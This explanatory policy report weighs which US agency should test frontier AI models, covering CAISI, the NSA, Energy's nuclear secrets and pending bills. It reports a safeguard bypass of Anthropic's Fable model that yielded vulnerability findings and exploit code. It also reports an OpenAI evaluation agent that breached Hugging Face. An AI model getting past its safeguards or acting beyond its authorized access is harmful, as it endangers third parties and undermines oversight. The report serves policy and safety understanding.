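# Which federal agency should test frontier AI models: Energy, Commerce, a new regulator or defense agencies

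## The agencies, what they test and why the choice is disputed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, several federal agencies test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. No law puts one agency in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), a small office in the Commerce Department, deals with the leading companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) has had a prominent part in reviewing models with advanced hacking ability since June 2026. The Department of Energy holds the nuclear secrets that an examiner would use to check what a model knows about weapon design. Officials, legislators and researchers disagree about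 which agency should lead, and some want a new regulator instead.

Lawmakers and the White House define frontier models differently. A framework that four senators published in April 2024 defines them partly by computing power. Under its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and is either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA designates a model as a "covered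 frontier model" when its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Somebody must test a model before anyone can know whether the order covers it, so the agency that makes the designation already has a role in testing.

### What the tests involve

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do serious harm or help a person do it. In cybersecurity, evaluators typically give the model hacking tools and a target inside a closed network, then record how far it gets, from finding a flaw to taking control of further machines. Biological tests rely more on questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. In a more expensive kind, evaluators give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary search tools, then compare what the groups can do. The difference is the model's "uplift", the help it adds to what a person already knows or could find.

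In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure may yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Accuracy was generally about 50 percent, the best models reached roughly 67 percent, and models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. These are the company's own figures, and they measure knowledge and restraint, not how much a novice would gain. Judging that would require comparing the models' performance with what a novice could find without them. Scale also keeps the questions private, because models learn widely distributed tests, so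 outsiders can do little to verify the results.

An examiner grading a model's answers to nuclear questions must know the correct answers, which may be Restricted Data, the information on nuclear weapons and nuclear material that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. An examiner without the proper clearance may be unable to tell whether a reply is dangerous or nonsense.

Pre-deployment testing, or testing a model before its developer releases it, matters most where release is irreversible. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Early access also lets evaluators test a version that the public never gets. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements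 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets around the safeguards. An ordinary subscription doesn't include access to these versions, so the company has to provide them, either willingly or under legal compulsion.

Even a test before release can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The breach began during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, with an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill might well not have covered this breach because, as Broadband Breakfast noted, it applies to systems offered to third parties and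 excludes incidents during structured testing. So far the agencies have responded to this risk with advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents might act without authorization during training or evaluation.

### The candidates

The Department of Energy's claim to test frontier AI models rests on its nuclear weapons work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Contractors run nearly all of the department's national laboratories, which employ weapons scientists and supercomputing specialists, many of whom routinely handle classified material.

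The Commerce Department's claim to the testing role rests on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for model testing.

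The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which recent documents, including the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order, call the Department of War. The NSA has taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing program. In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the program.

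Homeland Security is involved through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and the owners of power grids, water systems and hospitals defend their networks. CISA needs the findings of a hacking test even when another agency runs it, because its job is to get vulnerabilities fixed. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the department more authority than a testing role would, by letting it order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident.

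The remaining candidate, a new regulator, does not yet exist. Its advocates usually want it to have licensing power, so the law would forbid releasing a model until the agency permits it. The advocacy group ControlAI proposes a body that would license frontier developers and could fund itself with fees from the companies it oversees, much as the Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug makers.

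### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST. Leading companies voluntarily gave the institute details of their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) announced that the center would stay within NIST and act as the industry's contact for testing and joint research. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described the idea as a place to go for anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

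The testing work changed less than the language used to describe it. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, was largely the same and that the center still had no permanent legal standing. Foreign models did become more important. The old institute had conducted a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart. Under the new name, according to NIST's list of updates, the staff also evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

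The center was renamed again in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents other than statutes, but left the legal definition of the technology unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. By October the center's name had changed to match, and trade reporters began to write "CAISSI". NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats almost word for word duties that ETCentric had listed for the center in 2025, such as coordinating evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, with "SI" in place of "AI". The renaming gave the center no new power. Most of its record, including its May 2026 agreements with companies, carries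 the older name, CAISI.

### The senators' list of 2024

The argument over the right host is older than most of these arrangements. On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group what Senator Jack Reed's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called the first congressional framework devoted to the extreme risks of advanced AI. They had four threats in view: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. Their oversight body would have had real power. Developers would have notified it before starting to train a frontier model and would have needed a license from it before release, with stricter terms of distribution for riskier models. The senators left open who should wield that power, and offered Congress these options:

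- A, an "Interagency Coordinating Body": a new body, possibly on the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the panel of departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
- B, the "Department of Commerce", acting through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that administers export controls.
- C, the "Department of Energy", on the strength of its expertise in high-performance computing, its national laboratories and its experience with restricted data, classified information and national security.
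- D, a "New Agency", because the risks are novel and no existing agency's jurisdiction fits them well.

Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted a staff of AI scientists, AI engineers and specialists in the four threats. Other federal bodies could lend the specialists.

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security routinely grants and denies export licenses. A licensing scheme for AI models would need that experience, and NIST has little practice in refusing permission. Neither the NSA nor Homeland Security appears as a possible host, although a coordinating body could have included both. Two years later, the NSA had a key role in the government's program. A likely reason is that Executive Order 14409 dealt with hacking, which is one of the senators' four threats and an NSA specialty. The order does not settle who should examine a model for its knowledge of pathogens.

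### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological harm and chemical weapons. The head of NIST is also its acting director, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November. The NSA reviews hacking ability under June's Executive Order 14409. The Department of Energy takes part in evaluations that CAISI coordinates, though the examples in CAISI's list of risks don't include nuclear weapons. CISA works mostly on the consequences. On December 2 it joined the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director in a statement on discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and judged that they posed no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*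 (2026). No federal statute requires developers to submit to any of these evaluations or reviews. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out, and the bills that would impose duties on frontier developers remain proposals. A sponsor was still rewriting one of them, the FRONTIER Act, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

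Much of this could change soon. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days from October to recommend a federal response to the risks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

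The pending bills name different agencies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Under it, Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would examine the models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act turns to Homeland Security. Such choices reflect disagreements about what a tester most needs. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, which favors agencies that already handle secrets. ControlAI advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because legal rules on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The NSA's part in the voluntary program suggests that this obstacle can be overcome at least partly, but it is difficult to say how far the agency has done so because the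 participants' names are undisclosed.

People also disagree about how close the tester should be to the president. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the connection to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Members of Congress also have a stake, because the choice of agency affects which committees handle a bill. The House sent Gottheimer's bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and Lieu's to the Homeland Security Committee.

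## The four different jobs that people call testing

Gottheimer's bill can split "testing" between Commerce and the NSA because people use the word for at least four jobs: measuring what a model can do, setting the standard for a good measurement or an acceptable result, licensing a release, and ordering a developer to stop. In road traffic, a radar gun measures a car's speed, a legislature sets the limit, a motor vehicle office issues the driver's license, and a police officer pulls the driver over. Being best at building radar guns gives no one a special claim to the other three jobs, and the same may be true of being best at examining AI models.

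### What each job takes

Measuring takes no legal power as long as companies cooperate. CAISI had run 40 voluntary evaluations by early May 2026, according to SenX AI's *Daily AI News* (2026). If a company refuses, someone needs the power to demand access, though it doesn't have to be the evaluator. Measuring does take technical expertise. Evaluators have to draw out a model's full abilities, because a failed hacking attempt may only mean that they gave it poor tools. They also rely on the company's engineers. While CAISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and they stayed on to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

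A testing standard can specify how to run a test or what result is acceptable. Measurement scientists such as NIST's are good at the first task, which includes deciding how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use and how to count a partial success. The second task includes deciding how much hacking ability is too much. No experiment can answer that, since it depends on how much danger people will accept for how much benefit. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, makes this trade-off explicit. Under its definition, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An agency can publish voluntary standards without new power. To issue binding ones, it needs rulemaking authority from Congress and usually has to publish a draft and take comments first. It also has to hear from outsiders as well as every company, because a developer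 that helps to set the limit has an interest in where it is set.

Licensing requires a statute. A model stays off the market until the agency approves it, so the agency needs deadlines, an appeal procedure and staff who can decide on incomplete evidence. Companies that apply will compare their treatment closely with that of their rivals. "License" also has narrower meanings. An export license lets a company send a controlled item to a foreign person, and the FRONTIER Act would license private auditors, not the models themselves.

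With a stop order, by contrast, the developer can release a model and keep selling it until the government acts, and the government has to justify the order. An agency with this power must be able to act within hours and defend the order in court months later, which takes lawyers and investigators as well as engineers. It also has to know what a shutdown would disrupt, since network defenders may be relying on the model. Once the agency issues an order, it and the company are opponents, at least on the disputed point.

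### Who gets which job

CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 are already in operation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Two bills would go further. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a mandatory evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require the very largest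 developers to hire private auditors. The table describes both bills as introduced.

| Arrangement | Measuring | Setting the standard | Licensing a release | Ordering a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's voluntary agreements | CAISI, on models that companies choose to share | CAISI and NIST, through voluntary guidance on methods | Nobody | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, on models that companies choose to share | Treasury, NSA and CISA design a classified benchmark; the NSA director decides which models cross the threshold | Nobody | Nobody, though powers under other laws remain |
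| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy, with compulsory participation | Energy makes recommendations to Congress; there is no pass mark | Nobody, but a developer that doesn't take part may not deploy | Nobody, if the developer takes part; otherwise fines of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and private auditors | Congress defines acceptable risk; the Under Secretary writes minimum requirements | Nobody; the Under Secretary licenses the auditors | Secretary of Commerce |

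None of the four arrangements includes licensing in the full sense. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest. It would bar a developer from deploying a model unless the developer handed over its code, training data and model weights on request. But the developer could still release a model that did terribly in Energy's tests. The bill does not define when a developer has finished "participating", so a determined Secretary of Energy might hold up a release by asking for more material. Within 360 days Energy would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, informed by the tests and including any licensing requirements it thought necessary.

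When the proposals are sorted this way, many disputes over which agency should do the testing look like disputes over which job is meant. Someone who favors Energy because it employs weapons scientists is thinking about measurement, while someone who favors Commerce because it writes rules and controls exports is thinking about standards and stop orders. Both could be right. Congress could pass both bills, and the two departments would seldom conflict, because Energy would examine models while Commerce would regulate the companies' own precautions and hold the emergency power. Critics are also right that CAISI can't stop a dangerous release. That is a good reason to give somebody the power to stop releases, but a poor reason to take the measurement work away from CAISI.

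Separating the four jobs leaves some disputes unresolved. CAISI and the NSA both have a claim to measure hacking ability, and the June order left the Commerce Department, through NIST, with what the National Law Review called a consultative role. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to issue stop orders, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce. The bills conflict directly because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

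### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

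At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce requiring it, effective immediately, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The requirement was formally an export control, but it had the effect of a stop order.

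The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the importance of this, reporting that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but other researchers with access to the models and to Amazon's report could check the claim.

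Parts of the letter's legal basis were weak. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two authorities in the letter, a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had suggested that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Private letters like this, known as "is-informed" letters, are a familiar tool for stopping chip shipments to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls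 Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but how he reached the decision is less clear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation" of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he replied that CAISI, elsewhere in the department, handles assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead describes a struggle among people the president listens to, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. In this account, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went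 offline, and its findings had little influence.

Kessler's answer doesn't settle the matter, because he told the committee that CAISI had made the assessment but not what it had found. The only published hint comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on June 12, Lutnick acted against the view of his own experts, but if it reached that view later, its findings may have helped to end the controls. CAISI's reports could show when it reached that view, but a few days after the June 2 order, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

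On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled item reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The bureau's head soon told Congress that the assessing happened at CAISI.

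While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, he warned Altman against a public release without that approval. OpenAI complied, but Altman told his staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration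 had given its "green light" after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model publicly on July 9.

A White House official rejected the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The order's text is narrower. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement, but another section preserves all the powers agencies have under existing law, and Commerce claimed to have one. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary pathway. A request also carries more weight when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. Nobody outside the government can be sure that Lutnick would have acted if OpenAI had refused, but if he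 would have, OpenAI in effect went through licensing without a statute, criteria or a right of appeal.

CAISI's role in the GPT-5.6 decision is slightly clearer than its role in the Mythos and Fable decision, because CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before it was approved. Transformer nevertheless describes the center as peripheral to both decisions. Both can be true, since officials can require a test and then pay little attention to the result.

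The quarrel over Fable was mostly about the second job. By Anthropic's account, it and the government had looked at much the same evidence: a bypass that worked, some minor vulnerabilities and one exploit. They disagreed about whether this was bad enough to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and nobody had defined "bad enough" beforehand. Anthropic itself said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass, and it has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A standard from the companies is better than none, but a government would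 understandably want to write its own.

### Should the tester also decide?

People who want to keep the tester and the decider separate usually argue first that companies will be less candid with an agency that can block their products. An evaluator learns most when a company hands over a model without its safeguards and the company's engineers point out the weak spots. On this view, an agency that wants good measurements shouldn't also have the power to block.

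The claim about how companies behave is open to doubt. Pressure in June led Anthropic to promise government evaluators expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them and a significant allocation of computing power. Congress could also compel access, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. A defender of separation can reply that a company under compulsion discloses only what the evaluator asks for. That reply has force, because no statute can list the weaknesses that only the company's engineers have noticed.

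A worse problem with the conclusion is that separate offices protect candor only if the evaluator withholds its findings from the decider, who must then act without them. In June CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security had different staffs and powers but answered to the same secretary, so a company that confided in one could hardly count on the other not finding out.

Separating testing from decisions about models can also make measurement more neutral, but only if the evaluator controls what it publishes. An official who has just blocked a model has a reason to read an ambiguous result as alarming, and one who wants to approve a model has a reason to read it as harmless. An evaluator with no decision to defend has less reason to lean either way, but can still be controlled by the people who make the decision. In June, CAISI had no power to decide anything, and officials still told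 it to stop publishing.

People who want to combine the jobs cite events from the same summer. As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. They argue that findings everyone is free to ignore will change nothing, so the evaluator should have the power to act on them.

A tester that can't block a release can still be useful, because developers can fix the flaws it reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, lacks direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence across its government than CAISI has. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Still, this kind of influence depends on good relations and on ministers who want to listen, and a new government can quickly end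 it.

Combining the jobs also assumes that people who are good at finding out what a model can do are good at deciding what should happen next. The decision on Fable meant weighing a modest bypass against the loss to customers, the abilities of rival models and the reach of export law. A hacking expert has no special knowledge of most of these. Supporters of a merger could answer that the president's advisers had none either, and that the expert would at least have understood the evidence. That is a fair criticism of what happened in June, but it is a better argument for making officials read the evidence than for giving the decision to the laboratory.

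A law can give technical findings weight without a merger by requiring whoever decides to get a finding and respond to it in writing. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day of the order, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consult the new Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order, though the Secretary could overrule that official. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and orders could be renewed only with a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

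The link to measurement is the weakest part of the bill. A final order needs a written factual basis, but it needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the question. A Secretary who never published any methods would never have to produce an assessment, and a provisional order doesn't require one at all. It also isn't clear who would do the technical work. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives the Under Secretary's office no authorized funding and no special hiring authority, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Congress could fix much of this by requiring an assessment for every final order and naming the office that must write it.

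## Nuclear secrets and the case for the Department of Energy

The case for making the Department of Energy the lead tester starts with its expertise in nuclear weapons. If Congress required a written technical assessment before every stop order, some assessments might have to judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. Few people in the government could write those, and many of them work for the department or its contractors.

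### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

Most official secrets are secret because an official classified them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls. Nuclear information, by contrast, is secret until the government declassifies it or removes it from the Restricted Data category. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, defines this category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy.

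*Restricted Data*, an encyclopedia article, explains that because the definition begins with "all data", many people consider nuclear information "born classified", even when no US agency created it. On this reading, a physicist who works out something new about warheads at home has produced a government secret. In 1979 the government used the Act to sue *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked from unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the point. It is unsettled whether this reading covers text that a language model generates.

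These rules are older than the Department of Energy. In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The department later inherited the weapons work and the secrets, but it doesn't control all of the secrets alone. Under the declassification section published on govinfo, the Defense Department must agree before anyone releases information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the president settles disagreements.

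To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance and a job that depends on that specific information. Energy issues its own clearances, called Q and L. Anyone who works with weapon designs needs a Q, which requires about the same background investigation as a Top Secret clearance elsewhere. An L gives access only to the least sensitive Restricted Data. The Defense Department can certify its own people for access, but an evaluator at NIST would normally need Energy's approval, even with a Top Secret clearance for other work.

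Without such a clearance, an evaluator can check a model's answer about warhead design against an old textbook, but can't tell whether a claim that isn't in the textbook is a mistake or a secret. This matters because a secret could help someone build a bomb, while a mistake might only waste their time.

Calling an expert with a clearance doesn't fully solve the problem, because an expert who confirms that a model's answer is correct discloses the secret. The evaluator can't rely on labels either, since government documents that contain Restricted Data carry special markings but a model's answers don't. The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018) covers these markings and the subjects that should alert a reader.

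NIST is in much the same position as a company here, although it belongs to the government. Energy's rules on access permits, published by FindLaw, treat companies and other government agencies alike as "persons" who may hold a permit. These permits concern civil uses of nuclear energy, so they wouldn't help with warheads. A company can employ people with clearances. OpenAI has some, and they advise on nuclear uses of its models under its 2025 partnership with the national laboratories, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. But they can't share what they know with the uncleared colleagues who do most of the work on the models.

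### NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024 NNSA began to "red-team" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. NNSA's staff tested whether people could misuse Claude for nuclear purposes such as developing weapons. They worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Energy already had part of the infrastructure, namely Top Secret servers from Amazon's cloud division, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article.

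Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the work. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation. She may well have been right, but outsiders cannot judge how good the tests were without the results.

More is public about what came next. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

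NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations, because NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic generated several hundred prompts from NNSA's examples and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the set contained more than 300 prompts.

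In August 2025 Anthropic published preliminary figures showing that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were weapons queries, which leaves a small sample of about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. That error rate would be a serious nuisance in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would raise about 30 false alarms for each real catch.

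The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. But Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that intent remains hard to read from a chat, since a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask similar questions.

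Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* now aims to build a shared understanding of nuclear threats, evaluations and safeguards. That would be useful, but a classifier only helps a company notice dangerous conversations. It can't measure how much Claude could help someone build a bomb, and whatever NNSA learned about that is still secret.

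The public evidence of NNSA's testing comes mostly from these two projects. Much of what the agency has publicized since concerns its own use of AI. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's administrator described plans in 2026 to improve warhead designs with AI. These plans are part of the Genesis Mission, a science program for which Energy has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, according to Edwards (2026) in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. Working with AI companies gives Energy experience with their models, but it also raises a question about its independence. NNSA may have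 tested the models of 2026 as well, since such tests needn't become public.

### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument from secrets runs like this:

1. The gravest dangerous-capability tests need secret knowledge.
2. The Department of Energy holds that knowledge.
3. A tester should not have to borrow the knowledge it needs.
4. So the Department of Energy should lead the testing.

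Whether the gravest tests need secrets depends partly on what "gravest" means. If it means the worst harm a model might help cause, nuclear weapons clearly qualify, and grading a model's answers about them requires Restricted Data. If it also includes likelihood, the answer is less clear. The original science of the bomb is 80 years old, and North Korea built its weapons without help from an AI model, as Briefly recounts. A bomb-maker also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can supply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's new models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but gives no such rating for nuclear risk. That is only weak evidence that the nuclear danger is smaller, because a company without the secrets could hardly rate it with confidence.

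Most testing in biology doesn't require secret information. No law automatically classifies knowledge about viruses, and much of it is published in journals. An experienced virologist can grade a model's advice on growing a pathogen, and a laboratory can sometimes check the advice by trying a harmless version of the procedure. Some relevant information is secret, such as what the government knows about foreign weapons programs and gaps in its own defenses. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies mainly hold those secrets, while the health agencies have much of the practical experience with dangerous pathogens.

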